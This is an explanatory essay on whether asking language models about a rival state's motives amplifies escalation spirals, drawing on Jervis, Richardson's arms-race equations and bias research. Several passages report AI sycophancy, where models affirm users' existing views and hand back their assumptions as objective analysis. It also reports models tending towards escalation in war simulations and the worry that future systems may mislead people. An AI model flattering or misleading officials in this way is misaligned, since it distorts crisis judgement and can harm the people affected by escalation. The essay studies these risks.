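# Does consulting AI about a rival's motives make escalation spirals worse than human judgement alone?

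## Escalation spirals and what it would mean for AI advice to amplify them

In an escalation spiral, each side reads the other's defensive or limited acts as hostile and responds with stronger ones. Scholars of international politics have long used the idea to explain wars that neither side set out to fight, and private quarrels can escalate the same way. Officials, analysts and ordinary people now ask language models about their opponents' motives. Doing so might make them misread rivals and escalate more than they would alone or with human advisers, or it might have the opposite effect.

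Suppose a rival state moves several brigades towards a shared border. An official with an hour before a meeting pastes the reports into a language model and asks why. If the answer stresses preparation for an attack, the official may recommend reinforcements, and the rival, seeing them arrive, gains a reason to keep its own troops in place. An answer that stresses an exercise, or the rival's own fear, may lead the official to recommend a telephone call instead, which would lose a day if the rival is planning an attack.

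Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, describe a similar case in which a staff officer at US European Command gives a model data on recent Russian troop movements and asks it for ways to deter Moscow. They expect such use to spread but warn that a model cannot tell whether its input lacks relevant context. Before the May 2026 summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan raised a related worry in *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. They list a false assessment of an adversary's intent among the incidents for which the US and Chinese governments should prepare.

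### The security dilemma

The official's question is hard because the same brigades are consistent with both explanations. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the best-known account of this difficulty in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), which defines a security dilemma as a situation where many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. A householder can bar the windows without threatening the neighbours, but before the First World War, any navy large enough to keep Britain's shipping lanes open could also raid a coast or cut off a rival's trade. The foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas a superior British fleet would bring Britain no nearer to Berlin. Jervis thinks Grey was half right. Germany did build its fleet against Britain, but the British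 tended to forget how vulnerable German colonies and trade were to the British fleet.

Jervis explains the logic with Rousseau's stag hunt. If the hunters all stay at their posts, they catch a stag and eat well, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, he eats a little and the others get nothing. When states decide whether to arm, each most prefers that both disarm, then that only its rival disarms, then that both arm, and least of all that only it disarms. Both states would therefore rather disarm together, but each will arm if it doubts the other enough.

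How much doubt about a rival it takes to make a state arm depends on the payoffs. Jervis only ranks the four outcomes, so the values here are illustrative: 4 for mutual cooperation, 3 for arming while the rival cooperates, 2 for mutual arming and 1 for cooperating while the rival arms. If *p* is the chance that the rival cooperates, cooperating is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) on average and arming is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so cooperating is better only when *p* exceeds one half. If being left defenceless would be a catastrophe, worth −7 instead of 1, the threshold rises to nine tenths. An adviser who lowers a leader's estimate of *p* from 95 to 85 per cent then reverses the decision, even though neither state has changed what it wants.

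Advice can also tilt a decision towards competition by leaving out an option, even if everything in it is true. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared the case where only Britain built a line with the cases where only Russia did and where both did, and concluded that Britain should build, without considering the case where neither did.

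The security dilemma is worse when leaders do not recognize it. A government that knows its own weapons are defensive easily assumes that its rival knows this too, and so takes the rival's objections as proof of bad intent. In 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson told senators that any nation claiming to be the target of the North Atlantic Treaty should remember the proverb about the guilty who flee when nobody pursues them. An adviser who also assumes that the rival knows the weapons are defensive will confirm the government's belief.

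### The spiral model and the deterrence model

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis contrasted two accounts of conflict. A teaching note from MIT OpenCourseWare, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, lays out the steps of each. In the spiral model, one side punishes the other, believing this will improve its behaviour. The other side, frightened or angry, widens its aims or becomes more willing to use force. The first side concludes that the punishment was too mild and adds more. Two states with only minor differences can reach war this way, and the model's remedy is conciliation. Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* uses "spiral" more broadly, for any conflict process that feeds on itself. The narrower sense, in which each round contains a misreading, is the relevant one for an adviser on motives.

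In the deterrence model, one side makes a concession in the mistaken belief that it will satisfy the other. The other side infers weakness and demands more. When the conceding side draws a line, the aggressor wrongly assumes the warning is not serious and crosses it. A deterrence failure, in this sense, is an attack or demand that follows because a side underestimated a hostile rival or responded too weakly. Jervis, in *Deterrence and Perception*, adds that a threat works through the target's beliefs about how much harm would follow and how likely it is, so deterrence can fail when the two sides hold different beliefs about either.

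So firmness provokes a frightened rival, while restraint encourages an aggressive one. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, observes that people who argue over the two models mostly disagree about a particular state's intentions. An official who asks a language model why the brigades moved is therefore in effect asking which of the two models applies, and the choice of policy depends on the answer.

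The right response depends on more than the rival's motive. According to the MIT OpenCourseWare note, threats are safest against a state that is aggressive and knows it is. Some aggressors do not see themselves that way, the usual example being the Kaiser's Germany, and conciliation may be safer with them. Concessions are riskier when the rival is strong, when its claims are illegitimate or when what it demands would add to its power. In *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, Glaser (1992) refined both models by examining how a defender's military policy changes the adversary's goals and its view of the defender's resolve. These effects depend partly on the type of adversary. A useful adviser would have to consider these factors as well as classify the rival.

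### Misreading and escalating are separate

A misperception is a mistaken judgement of a rival's intentions or capabilities, and it can overstate or understate the threat. Escalation, by contrast, is a change in what the sides do. Whether a hostile or calm reading is correct depends on the rival, so a calm reading is not necessarily a safeguard against error.

| | Adviser or leader reads the rival as hostile | Adviser or leader reads the rival as benign |
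|---|---|---|
| **Rival is defensive** | Misperception; a firm reply risks a spiral. American leaders explaining China's entry into the Korean War, 1950 | Correct; restraint avoids a spiral. The US Air Force's response to the Soviet alert of 1983 |
| **Rival is aggressive** | Correct; firmness may deter, or war may come anyway. Robert Vansittart on Hitler | Misperception; restraint risks a deterrence failure. The British appeasers of the 1930s |

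The Korean case comes from Jervis. As American troops advanced towards the Yalu River, Acheson saw no danger that China would intervene in self-defence, because he thought the Chinese understood that the United States did not threaten them. American leaders had misjudged how their advance looked to China, so when China did intervene, they concluded that only unremitting hostility could explain it.

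In 1983 the calmer response turned out well. During the NATO exercise Able Archer, the Soviet 4th Air Army went on alert. The alert included preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that obtains declassified records. Leonard Perroots, then head of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe, chose not to respond in kind. The Archive recounts that US reviewers later judged the choice "fortuitous, if ill-informed", because nobody had briefed the officers on changes in Soviet thinking. Perroots (1989), in *End of Tour Report Addendum*, recalled that decision-makers found it hard to believe such a "benign" exercise could have caused a serious reaction. Historians disagree about how near the episode came to war. Either way, the officers acted well without understanding how the exercise might look from Moscow, so their success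 is weak evidence for trusting a calm adviser in another crisis.

The bottom row of the table matters just as much. Vansittart, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, concluded soon after Hitler took power that Germany would rearm as fast as it could to overturn the existing order. He was right, though Jervis doubts that he reasoned better or had more evidence than those who disagreed with him. The appeasers had learned from 1914 to fear needless spirals, and they treated an aggressor as an insecure power with limited grievances. A language model that strongly tended to recommend dialogue would have supported the appeasers' case.

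Understanding a rival accurately can even bring a war forward. Jervis argues that Britain and France would have fought much earlier, when the balance favoured them, if they had understood Hitler. Threats can also escalate without either side misreading the other. The United States and Japan moved step by step towards war through the 1930s because Japan would not give up its domination of China and the United States would not accept it. A study that only counts escalatory recommendations would count a sound warning about an aggressor as a failure.

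Real cases are also hard to score. Jervis points out that a state's intentions may stay uncertain even when every record is open, and that one outcome cannot refute a forecast of "probably aggressive". A well-calibrated leader who puts the chance of attack at 70 per cent should see no attack in about three such cases out of ten. Scoring is easier in the laboratory, where an experimenter can fix the rival's motive in advance and present the same case to many people.

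When a rival's motive is uncertain, Jervis recommends a policy that combines firmness with credible reassurance and would not fail disastrously if its assumption about the motive turned out to be wrong. By that standard, an AI answer that confidently gives an official a single motive may do harm even when that motive is the most likely one.

### Consulting a model and handing it the decision

Consultation means asking a model for an interpretation or advice while a person still makes the decision, whereas delegation means letting the model decide. Public worry about military AI has centred on what Elbaum and Panter call battle management, which is software for tactical and operational choices in combat. Critics fear that people will no longer take part in those choices. Helping a senior official judge a rival is a different use of AI and can go wrong in different ways.

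Much of the best-known research tests delegation, where the model makes the decision itself. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models lead rival nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises. Each model chose a public signal and a private action, and no person decided whether to act on its reasoning. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) casts a model as strategic adviser to a fictional state, but the experiment ends when the model picks a level of pressure between 0 and 10, so it does not test consultation either. These tests show which choices a model tends to make, but not what an official would do after reading its advice.

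A person who consults an AI words the question and then decides what to do with the reply. Problems at the first step are often framing effects, in which the wording of a question changes the answer even though the facts stay the same. The nuclear-strike experiment holds nine rounds of crisis history fixed and varies only the language of the prompt, while CSIS's *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* gives models 400 scenarios with the country names swapped. Everyday requests carry frames too, as when an officer asks for ways to deter Russia and so assumes that Russia needs deterring.

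Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. The Associated Press (2026) reported on a study in the journal *Science* that found it, in varying degrees, in all 11 AI systems tested. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports that when people sought advice, models were on average 49 per cent more likely than humans to affirm the user's existing view. That work concerned personal relationships. Applied to the border case, it suggests that a model may reinforce what an official already believes, whether that is a suspicion of an attack or a hope for the best.

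Officials who consult AI can make two opposite errors. Automation bias is following a machine's advice when it is wrong and the user could have checked it. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. Neither error affects spirals in the same way every time. For example, an official who dismisses a correct, calming answer keeps a hostile misreading of the rival that the answer could have corrected.

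### Three comparisons inside one question

AI advice amplifies an escalation spiral if it makes the spiral more likely or more severe than it would be under a stated comparison. "Human judgement alone" could mean several comparisons, including officials with no adviser and officials with a human adviser. In an invented example, 100 officials face a rival that is in fact defensive. Thirty read it as hostile without advice, 25 with advice from a language model, and 20 with advice from a human. The model reduces misreading compared with no adviser but increases it compared with a human adviser. Any real result could depend on the comparison in the same way.

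Comparing AI advice with no adviser fits cases where someone would otherwise judge alone, such as an analyst working without colleagues or a person puzzling over an angry message from a former partner. The most direct evidence comes from experiments in which people bring a conflict to a chatbot, and research on unaided judgement provides the baseline. Controlled prompt tests measure which way a model's advice leans, but not whether anyone follows it.

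A fair comparison of AI and human advisers keeps the rival and the facts the same and changes only the source of advice. Simulated crises that place models beside human experts provide evidence about the content of the advice, and advice-taking experiments provide evidence about how much weight people give it. Human advisers are an imperfect baseline. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reuses a set of foreign-policy experiments by Joshua Kertzer and colleagues that covered 760 individuals, 406 groups of equals and 365 groups in which a leader heard advisers and then decided. In one task, participants judged whether a damaging military incident was deliberate. Neither discussion among equals nor consultation with advisers significantly reduced the biases found in individuals in the original experiments, so a language model that left such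 biases in place would have done no worse than those advisers. Zhu and colleagues replaced the participants with simulated ones, so their results show how well models imitate people and do not test the effect of consulting a model.

Governments are more likely to add AI to the advisers they already have. An AI model might then catch an option that the staff missed, as happened with the Seistan memorandum. It might also remove a check, because if two advisers consult the same model before writing their memoranda, the official may mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. Evidence of use in ministries and armed forces mostly concerns this arrangement. It can show who consults the model and at what stage, but rarely what the same officials would have decided without it. Theory applies to all three comparisons, because numerical models of spirals can show how much a small bias in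 each reading of a rival's motives matters as the two sides keep responding to each other.

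## Theory: how an adviser's bias could speed or slow a spiral

The English meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson devised the best-known mathematical model of an arms race. The Peace Research Institute Oslo's *Lewis F Richardson* explains that each country in the model adds arms in response to the other's arsenal (the threat) and holds back in response to the size of its own (the burden). A simplified version shows how an adviser's small but steady error about a rival can grow as the two sides keep reacting to each other.

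### A two-sided reaction model

Suppose that states A and B each set a level of military readiness and revise it every round after seeing the other's level. A follows this rule:

*A's next level = m_A × k × B's current level + g*

B follows the same rule with its own adviser's distortion, *m_B*. Here *k* is the share of the rival's readiness that a state matches, and *g* is the readiness the state would keep up anyway because of old grievances. The value of *m* is 1 for an accurate adviser, 1.2 for one that makes the rival look a fifth more hostile than it is, and 0.8 for one that makes it look a fifth less hostile.

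Let *k* be 0.9 and *g* be 1. With accurate advisers, both states settle at 10, because 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10. In the table, both states start at 10 and the distortions begin after that.

| A's adviser | B's adviser | Levels of A and B after ten rounds | Levels of A and B in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Accurate | 10 and 10 | 10 and 10 |
| Inflates by a fifth | Accurate | 18.5 and 17.7 | 74 and 68 |
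| Inflates by a fifth | Inflates by a fifth | 36 and 36 | Growth without limit |
| Deflates by a fifth | Accurate | 5.5 and 5.9 | 4.9 and 5.4 |
| Deflates by a fifth | Deflates by a fifth | 3.8 and 3.8 | 3.6 and 3.6 |
| Inflates by a fifth | Deflates by a fifth | 9.5 and 8.4 | 9.4 and 7.7 |

In the second row, one biased adviser eventually raises both states' readiness about sevenfold. B's adviser is accurate, since A really has armed. Most of the increase comes from the two states reacting to each other. With accurate advisers, an extra unit of readiness in A leads B to add 0.9, which leads A to add 0.81, and then 0.66 after the next exchange, until A has added about 5.3 units in all. When A's adviser inflates by a fifth, each exchange returns 0.97 of a unit instead of 0.81, and the total is nearly 36. If both advisers inflate, each exchange returns more than one unit for every unit added,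 so the levels never settle.

In general, the two states settle only if *m_A × m_B × k²* is less than 1. With *k* at 0.9, a single biased adviser can inflate by up to 23 per cent before the race escalates without limit, but if both states have one, each can inflate by only 11 per cent. The last row of the table shows that a calming adviser on one side can offset an alarmist on the other.

Over many crises, however, errors that lean neither way overall still raise the average level of arms in this model. If both advisers inflate by 5 per cent in half of all crises and deflate by 5 per cent in the rest, the states settle at 18.2 when the advisers inflate and 6.9 when they deflate. The average is 12.5, compared with 10 for accurate advisers.

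### The assumptions behind the numbers

These figures are illustrative, not estimates for any real rivalry. The effect is so large mainly because *k* is close to 1. If each state matched only half of its rival's readiness, the level would be 2 with accurate advisers and only 2.5 with two advisers inflating by a fifth. A modest bias therefore matters much more between states that already react to each other almost one for one.

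Where the bias enters matters just as much. In the table, the adviser exaggerates everything the rival does in every round. Suppose instead that A's adviser encourages a general dislike of B, which raises A's fixed grievance *g* by a fifth. A then settles at 11.1 and B at 10.9, instead of 74 and 68. An official who asks a language model about each new troop movement is closer to the first case, if the model errs in the same direction each time. One long conversation about a rival's history may be closer to the second.

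Three simplifications make the model unreliable as a guide to policy. First, each state follows its adviser completely. If A's officials moved only halfway towards the inflated reading, the effective distortion would be a tenth, and A and B would settle at about 18 and 17. Second, nothing limits what the states can spend. Third, neither state wants anything the other has, so low readiness never invites an attack. Because the model leaves out such deterrence failures, deflation always looks beneficial.

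Richardson's own version uses continuous time. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (Faria and Martynyuk, 2026) writes it as *dx/dt = ky − ax + g* and *dy/dt = lx − by + h*, where *x* and *y* are the two arsenals, *k* and *l* measure each side's response to the threat, *a* and *b* measure the burden of arms, and *g* and *h* measure hostility. The arsenals settle if *ab* is greater than *kl*, which the paper interprets as economic self-restraint outweighing mutual fear. Biased advisers would multiply *kl* by *m_A × m_B*. With *a* and *b* equal to 1 and *k* and *l* equal to 0.9, this gives the same breaking point as the simplified model.

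The equations describe real rivals with mixed success. According to PRIO, some evidence from military spending over time, for example in India and Pakistan, fits such models. But Smith, in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, points out that Richardson left open what the variables refer to, so nobody can estimate or test the model without adding an interpretation. Annual defence budgets are also very different from an official's reading of a troop movement within the hour. The model is more useful for showing what a researcher would need to measure: how far advice shifts each reading, in which direction, and whether the shift recurs.

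### Counting the same evidence twice

An adviser can distort an official's reading of a rival's motives without adding any false information. Suppose the official initially thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the rival is aggressive, or odds of 3 to 7. Reports then arrive of brigades near the border, and the official judges such reports to be 1.5 times as likely if the rival is aggressive as if it is defensive. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 gives 4.5 to 7, or 39 per cent.

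The official now pastes the same reports into a language model and gets the answer that the movements are consistent with preparation for an attack. The official treats this as a second opinion and gives it a weight of 2 to 1, which raises the odds of aggression to 9 to 7, or 56 per cent. The answer adds no new information about the rival, so the right figure is still 39 per cent. This double counting alone would turn a decision to hold back into a decision to arm under the first set of payoffs in the stag hunt example, where the threshold is one half.

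The official should have asked how much more often the model would give that answer about an aggressive rival than about a defensive one, given the same reports and the same wording. If it would call the movements threatening nine times out of ten in both cases, the answer carries no information and should not change the odds. A weight of 2 to 1 would be right if the model gave the hostile answer for, say, 80 per cent of aggressive rivals and 40 per cent of defensive ones. That could happen if it drew on knowledge that the official lacked, such as how the rival's army usually conducts exercises in that season.

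The two situations are difficult to tell apart from inside a conversation. *AI Chatbots and Trust*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier, describes a study of personal advice in which participants could not distinguish sycophantic answers from objective ones. Human advisers create the same problem when they have all read the same cable. But an official usually knows which colleagues were at the briefing and can ask them what else they know.

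Double counting can also make an official underestimate a threat. If the reports had favoured a defensive rival by 1.5 to 1, the official's belief in aggression would have fallen from 30 to 22 per cent. If the adviser had then echoed that reassuring view, and the official had again counted the echo as 2 to 1 evidence, the belief would have fallen to 12.5 per cent, which could leave a state unprepared for an attack.

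### The case for amplification

The argument that consulting AI worsens escalation spirals rests on four premises: models repeat users' views back to them, make guesses seem more authoritative, and speed up decisions, and rivals who use similar models may make the same errors.

In *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo (2026) makes the first two arguments together. She warns that AI may amplify leaders' biases by handing back their own assumptions "with the authority of objective analysis". In *Digital Yes-Men*, Kwik (2025) makes a similar argument about software that helps armed forces choose targets and plan operations. Kwik expects sycophancy to aggravate an officer's existing biases straight away and, over time, to make the whole organisation trust the system too much. The Asser Institute's notice of *Digital Yes-Men* (2025) gives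 the example of a system that tells an officer a target is clear of civilians when a family has just moved in to shelter from bombing. The institute, where Kwik works, attributes sycophancy partly to training, because the people who rate a model's answers prefer those that match their own beliefs.

The officer in that example could send a drone to look. A drone can't observe a rival's intentions, so an adviser's mistaken agreement about them may last much longer. If that mistake also shapes the reply to the rival, the rival's reaction may appear to confirm it.

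However, an AI that echoes its user strengthens hope as well as suspicion, so the premise predicts more deterrence failures as well as more spirals. It predicts a net rise in escalation only if the people who consult AI in a crisis are mostly suspicious already, or if errors towards alarm do more damage, as they do in the reaction model. Presidents have always had flatterers, so the comparison with human advisers depends on whether models flatter more than staff do. That is harder still to judge, because the measured effects of sycophancy come mainly from personal disputes.

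Developers can also reduce sycophancy, an AI adviser's tendency to agree with its user. The Asser Institute describes two technical remedies: training models on text in which someone challenges a wrong assumption, and penalising them for agreeing when the user is wrong. Officers can learn to avoid wording that invites agreement. Kwik regards training officers as necessary because he doubts that design alone can ever remove sycophancy.

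A workshop at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace supports the premise about authority. Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024), in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, gave technology and regional experts a fictional Chinese blockade of Taiwan and asked what AI would change. One participant compared having an AI system in a national security meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table. Chivvis and Kavanagh worry that an analyst might hesitate to contradict such a system, and that a group short of time might converge on its view.

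In *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit*, Calabria (2026) extends the worry to nuclear crises, where an overconfident leader may overestimate how vulnerable the enemy's forces are to a first strike. Calabria adds that a future system that makes fewer routine errors may also be better at misleading people. The first-strike error concerns capabilities, so it could lead to war even if both sides understood each other's motives perfectly.

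An adviser's authority is especially hard to test on questions about intentions. An article from the US Army War College contrasts a system that identifies enemy vehicles, whose answers operators can in principle verify, with language models that help analyse intelligence. In *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2026) makes the related point that there is no reason to believe the sources a chatbot lists are the ones that produced its answer. Readers who take the time can still check whether those sources support the answer.

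People do not automatically defer to machines, however. When Chivvis and Kavanagh offered their experts a hypothetical assistant that proposed military options, the experts immediately wanted to know how it worked and to weigh its suggestions against the views of the people in the room. *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026) reports experiments in which Israeli military personnel showed algorithm aversion more often than automation bias. The authority premise probably holds for some users and some tasks, and its strength varies with measured reliance on AI.

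Speed matters because a spiral builds with each round of exchanges. In the reaction model with two inflating advisers, readiness rises from 10 to 16 in three rounds and to 36 in ten. If AI let governments fit ten exchanges into a week that once held three, the same bias would raise readiness much further before diplomats could intervene. An essay in War on the Rocks (2026), an online defence magazine, argues that AI can narrow the options before a commander realises that anyone has made a choice. It attributes this to institutions that reward tempo and apparent certainty over deliberation, which suggests that slower software would not solve the problem.

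AI may also slow decisions. Chivvis and Kavanagh note that it produces more material for officials to weigh and authenticate. They describe a fake video of Chinese forces arresting Taiwan's president, which officials would have to investigate while the public demanded a tougher response. Delay does not always calm a rivalry. Faria and Martynyuk show that Richardson's equations can become unstable when both sides react too late, even if self-restraint outweighs mutual fear. For two identical states, the longest safe delay is π divided by 2(*a* + *k*), so stronger mutual fear shortens it. With longer delays, each state responds to an arsenal that has already changed, and arms levels overshoot and swing. Faria and Martynyuk also correct a 1978 analysis by the mathematician W. W. Hill, which had put the safe delay three times too high.

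This objection to the speed premise is real but limited. Faria and Martynyuk delay each state's reaction to its own burden as well as to the threat. If governments felt their own burden at once and lagged only in observing the rival, delay alone could not destabilise the equations. The equations also describe arms programmes, which run for years. In a crisis that lasts days, a pause gives officials time to learn that a troop movement was an exercise, and the equations omit that kind of learning.

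The fourth premise would do the most damage if it were true. If each side's adviser inflates hostility in one crisis out of five and the errors are independent, both advisers inflate it in only 4 crises out of 100, and just one does in 32. If the two sides instead use models with identical faults, both inflate it in 20. The total number of errors is the same, but they now occur in the same crises, which in the reaction model turns a high plateau into growth without limit.

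Direct evidence that rival governments share errors in this way is lacking. The World Economic Forum's *How AI is rewriting the decisions that leaders need to make* (2026) argues that companies using the same models develop the same blind spots. The nearest argument about states is in Erskine's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, an Australian National University collection of policy briefs on how AI might affect decisions to go to war. In one brief, the legal scholar Ashley Deeks lists the unintended interaction of two AI-driven systems as a source of error, and recommends that allies test how their systems behave towards each other in both adversarial and cooperative settings. Deeks is concerned with any interaction between systems, whether or not they share faults.

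Shared faults could also be calming, in which case both sides would underreact. The argument from shared faults also partly conflicts with the first premise, because if models mainly echo their users, officials in two hostile capitals will get different answers from the same model. If both sets of officials were suspicious, their errors would still coincide, but the suspicion would be the cause, and a common model would matter less than common habits of questioning.

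A rival's use of AI may make its moves harder to understand. In the Taiwan workshop, the experts struggled to interpret Chinese moves once they heard that an AI system might be making the decisions. Chivvis and Kavanagh cite Jervis's finding that people see others' actions as more planned than they are, and fear that officials would mistake a malfunction for a deliberate act. They also cite an experiment by Michael Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg in which participants were more willing to retaliate after an accident with an adversary's AI-enabled weapon than after one involving only a human operator. That experiment concerned weapons, so it is unclear whether a government whose officials had only consulted a chatbot would get more benefit of the doubt.

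### The case for dampening

Advocates of AI advice point out that people in a crisis are tired and frightened, have read only part of the relevant material, and have careers to protect. A language model could help with each of these problems.

Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes, two scholars of diplomacy, give the most developed version of the argument in their brief in Erskine's collection. They want leaders to exercise "security dilemma sensibility", which means being open to the possibility that the other side is acting out of fear and recognising that one's own actions may have helped cause that fear. They think AI could encourage this by finding patterns in historical and current data that analysts miss, and they support the idea with thought experiments on the Cuban Missile Crisis and Able Archer.

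Able Archer shows how such an adviser could help and where it could fall short. Routine prompts from an adviser to consider how an exercise might look from Moscow would have raised a question that the American officers had little reason to ask. But a model with no more information about Soviet thinking than those officers had could have presented Soviet fear only as a general possibility. Wheeler and Holmes themselves warn that heavy reliance on AI could depersonalise diplomacy, since leaders often build trust face to face. Encouraging sympathy for a rival's fears could also be dangerous, because a leader facing a real aggressor may need less of it, as the appeasers of the 1930s did.

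An adviser's wide reading may help most with base rates, or how often similar events have led to war. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* argues that wars and militarised crises are rare, so a system trained on past patterns would treat them as rare unless people intervened. Suppose that 5 per cent of build-ups like the one at the border have preceded an attack, and that new evidence is four times as likely if an attack is coming as if it is not. The correct estimate of the chance of attack is about 17 per cent, but an official who ignores the base rate and starts from even odds would put it at 80 per cent. An adviser that supplied the base rate would prevent a serious overreaction.

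The CSIS argument fits a system that classifies surveillance flights better than it fits a chatbot. Historians write far more about the crises that led to war than about the many exercises that ended on schedule, so a language model's training text may make war look common. Choosing the right comparison is also difficult. Few troop movements are followed by an attack, but perhaps many of those that include field hospitals and blood supplies are. An adviser that quoted the rate for all troop movements when assessing one with medical supplies would be dangerously reassuring.

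CSIS also argues that more information reduces tension, because algorithms can narrow uncertainty even if they never remove it. This is plausible for capabilities, such as how many brigades have moved and how much fuel they carry, but weaker for motives, which even a full count of the brigades would not reveal.

The games behind the CSIS essay provide evidence about how people react to a rival's AI, but little about consulting AI, because no player received AI advice. In 2023 its researchers gave 29 national security professionals, each with at least ten years' experience, a fictional crisis between nuclear rivals. The players were split into two groups that differed only in whether they knew how far the rival had adopted AI. Unknown to them, the rival's moves followed a script that became more aggressive each round. In the first round each player picked three responses from a menu of 24,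 and the two groups' choices did not differ by a statistically significant amount. The group that did not know about the rival's AI discussed diplomatic outreach more. With only 29 players, the games could easily have missed a moderate effect.

A more practical argument is that a model can produce alternative explanations on demand. Chivvis and Kavanagh suggest using one to argue against a preferred strategy or to check that officials have considered every major option. This could counter groupthink and the tendency to fix on the first option or the latest report. According to Tech Brew (2024), Jacquelyn Schneider, a political scientist who runs war games, also thinks AI could help diplomats identify blind spots and assess what an adversary might do. Such an adviser could have supplied the option that the Seistan memorandum omitted.

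However, the officials who most need alternatives may be the least likely to ask for them. A list of alternatives also doesn't show how likely each one is. *Algorithmic Doctrinal Reinforcement* (2026), an article in the journal of the United Service Institution of India, argues that military AI fails less at imagining the unexpected than at giving it priority. An answer that places "the rival may be afraid of us" sixth of seven possibilities meets a request for alternatives but will probably change nothing. A standing rule would depend less on the official's curiosity. It would require every explanation to include the best defensive and the best aggressive reading, each with the evidence that would count against it.

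Unlike a human adviser, a model does not get tired or afraid, so lost sleep does not affect its tenth answer at four in the morning. But sycophancy tends to get worse the longer a person interacts with a model, as the researcher Dana Calacci told Scientific American. Users also convey their own fear through how they word their questions and which facts they include. Calm prose does not guarantee cautious advice either. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) notes that models playing leaders in extreme simulated crises often tended towards escalation. Fear can make people panic, but it also sometimes restrains them, and a system that feels no fear lacks that restraint.

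Finally, a model has no career or department to look after, whereas a human adviser may exaggerate a threat to protect a budget, or keep quiet about one to avoid contradicting a superior. But training rewards models in a roughly similar way for pleasing people, because raters favour agreement. Chivvis and Kavanagh also expect systems built by government departments to reflect their developers' assumptions, and they point out that the best-funded agencies will probably build the most capable ones. If the US Defense Department owned the leading system, the department's influence in a crisis could grow, and its assumptions might be harder to spot in a machine's answer than in a general's. Consulting a second system from the State Department would provide some check if the two systems ran on different underlying models.

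## How people judge rivals without AI, alone and with human advisers

An official who doesn't ask a language model about a rival relies on personal judgement, colleagues or intelligence reports. Researchers have studied the errors of all three for decades. AI advice amplifies a spiral only if it does worse than these sources.

### Character and circumstance

People tend to explain a rival's hostile acts by its character and their own by circumstances. In a 1967 experiment, the psychologists Jones and Harris had participants read short essays for or against Fidel Castro and estimate the writers' real opinions. Some participants were told that the writers had chosen their side, and others that it had been assigned. The two groups' estimates differed only slightly, and even participants who knew that the side had been assigned took a pro-Castro essay as a sign of pro-Castro views. Kahneman and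 Renshon (2009), in *Hawkish Biases*, use the experiment to introduce the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to give too much weight to a person's disposition and too little to the situation.

The pattern reverses when a disliked rival behaves well. Heradstveit interviewed political activists in Egypt, Israel, Jordan, Lebanon and Syria and found that they attributed their adversaries' hostile acts to character but their friendly acts to circumstances. A suspicious observer can therefore keep the same opinion whatever the rival does, blaming aggression if the brigades stay at the border and crediting pressure if they leave.

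Knowing about the error gives little protection, since students who had learned about it still made it. Thinking harder can even make it worse. In an experiment by Kramer, participants who spent several minutes imagining the other players' motives and strategies in a computer game became more suspicious of them and more confident in their mistaken judgements. Asking a chatbot about an opponent's motives also involves dwelling on them, so a study of AI advice would have to separate the effect of the answers from the effect of the extra thinking.

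People also overestimate how clearly others can see their intentions, and a government that thinks its peaceful aims are obvious sees little need to reassure its rivals. Participants in a truth-telling game thought their lies were more obvious than they were, and negotiators thought the other side understood their preferences better than it did. Kahneman and Renshon see the same mistake in Acheson's belief that China had no reason to fear the American advance to the Yalu. Beijing had already warned that it would intervene if troops other than South Korea's crossed the 38th parallel.

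### Who made the offer

Reactive devaluation is the tendency to value a proposal less because an adversary made it. In a study by Maoz, Ward and colleagues, Israeli Jews rated a real Israeli-written peace plan lower when the researchers attributed it to the Palestinians. The effect also appeared when a proposal came from Yitzhak Rabin's dovish Israeli government. Hawkish Jewish participants thought it was bad for Israel and good for the Palestinians, while Israeli Arabs thought the opposite.

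Some of this discounting is reasonable, because a rival knows its own interests and may have hidden a trap in the text. The experiment shows that people discount a rival's offer, but not how much of the discount is a mistake. An adviser could reduce mistaken discounting by assessing the terms before learning who wrote them. This is easier to arrange with a language model than with a colleague, who may already know from the news who made the offer.

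### The argument that biases favour hawks

Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who won the Nobel prize in economics, and Jonathan Renshon, a political scientist, first made their general argument in the magazine *Foreign Policy* in 2007. They claimed that cognitive biases lead national leaders to "exaggerate the evil intentions of adversaries" (quoted in *Harvard Magazine*) and to concede too little in negotiations. They argued that a leader who hears one hawk and one dove will find the hawk more persuasive than he or she should. Of the seven biases in their 2009 chapter, three are the errors about character, transparency and authorship, and four concern success, loss and risk.

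One of the four is overconfidence. Johnson, McDermott and colleagues asked participants to rank themselves against the other players, then had them lead fictional countries through a six-round wargame. Most were too optimistic, and those who attacked without provocation were especially likely to be, although this effect was statistically significant only for men. War becomes more likely when both sides overrate their chances, because each may then expect to win.

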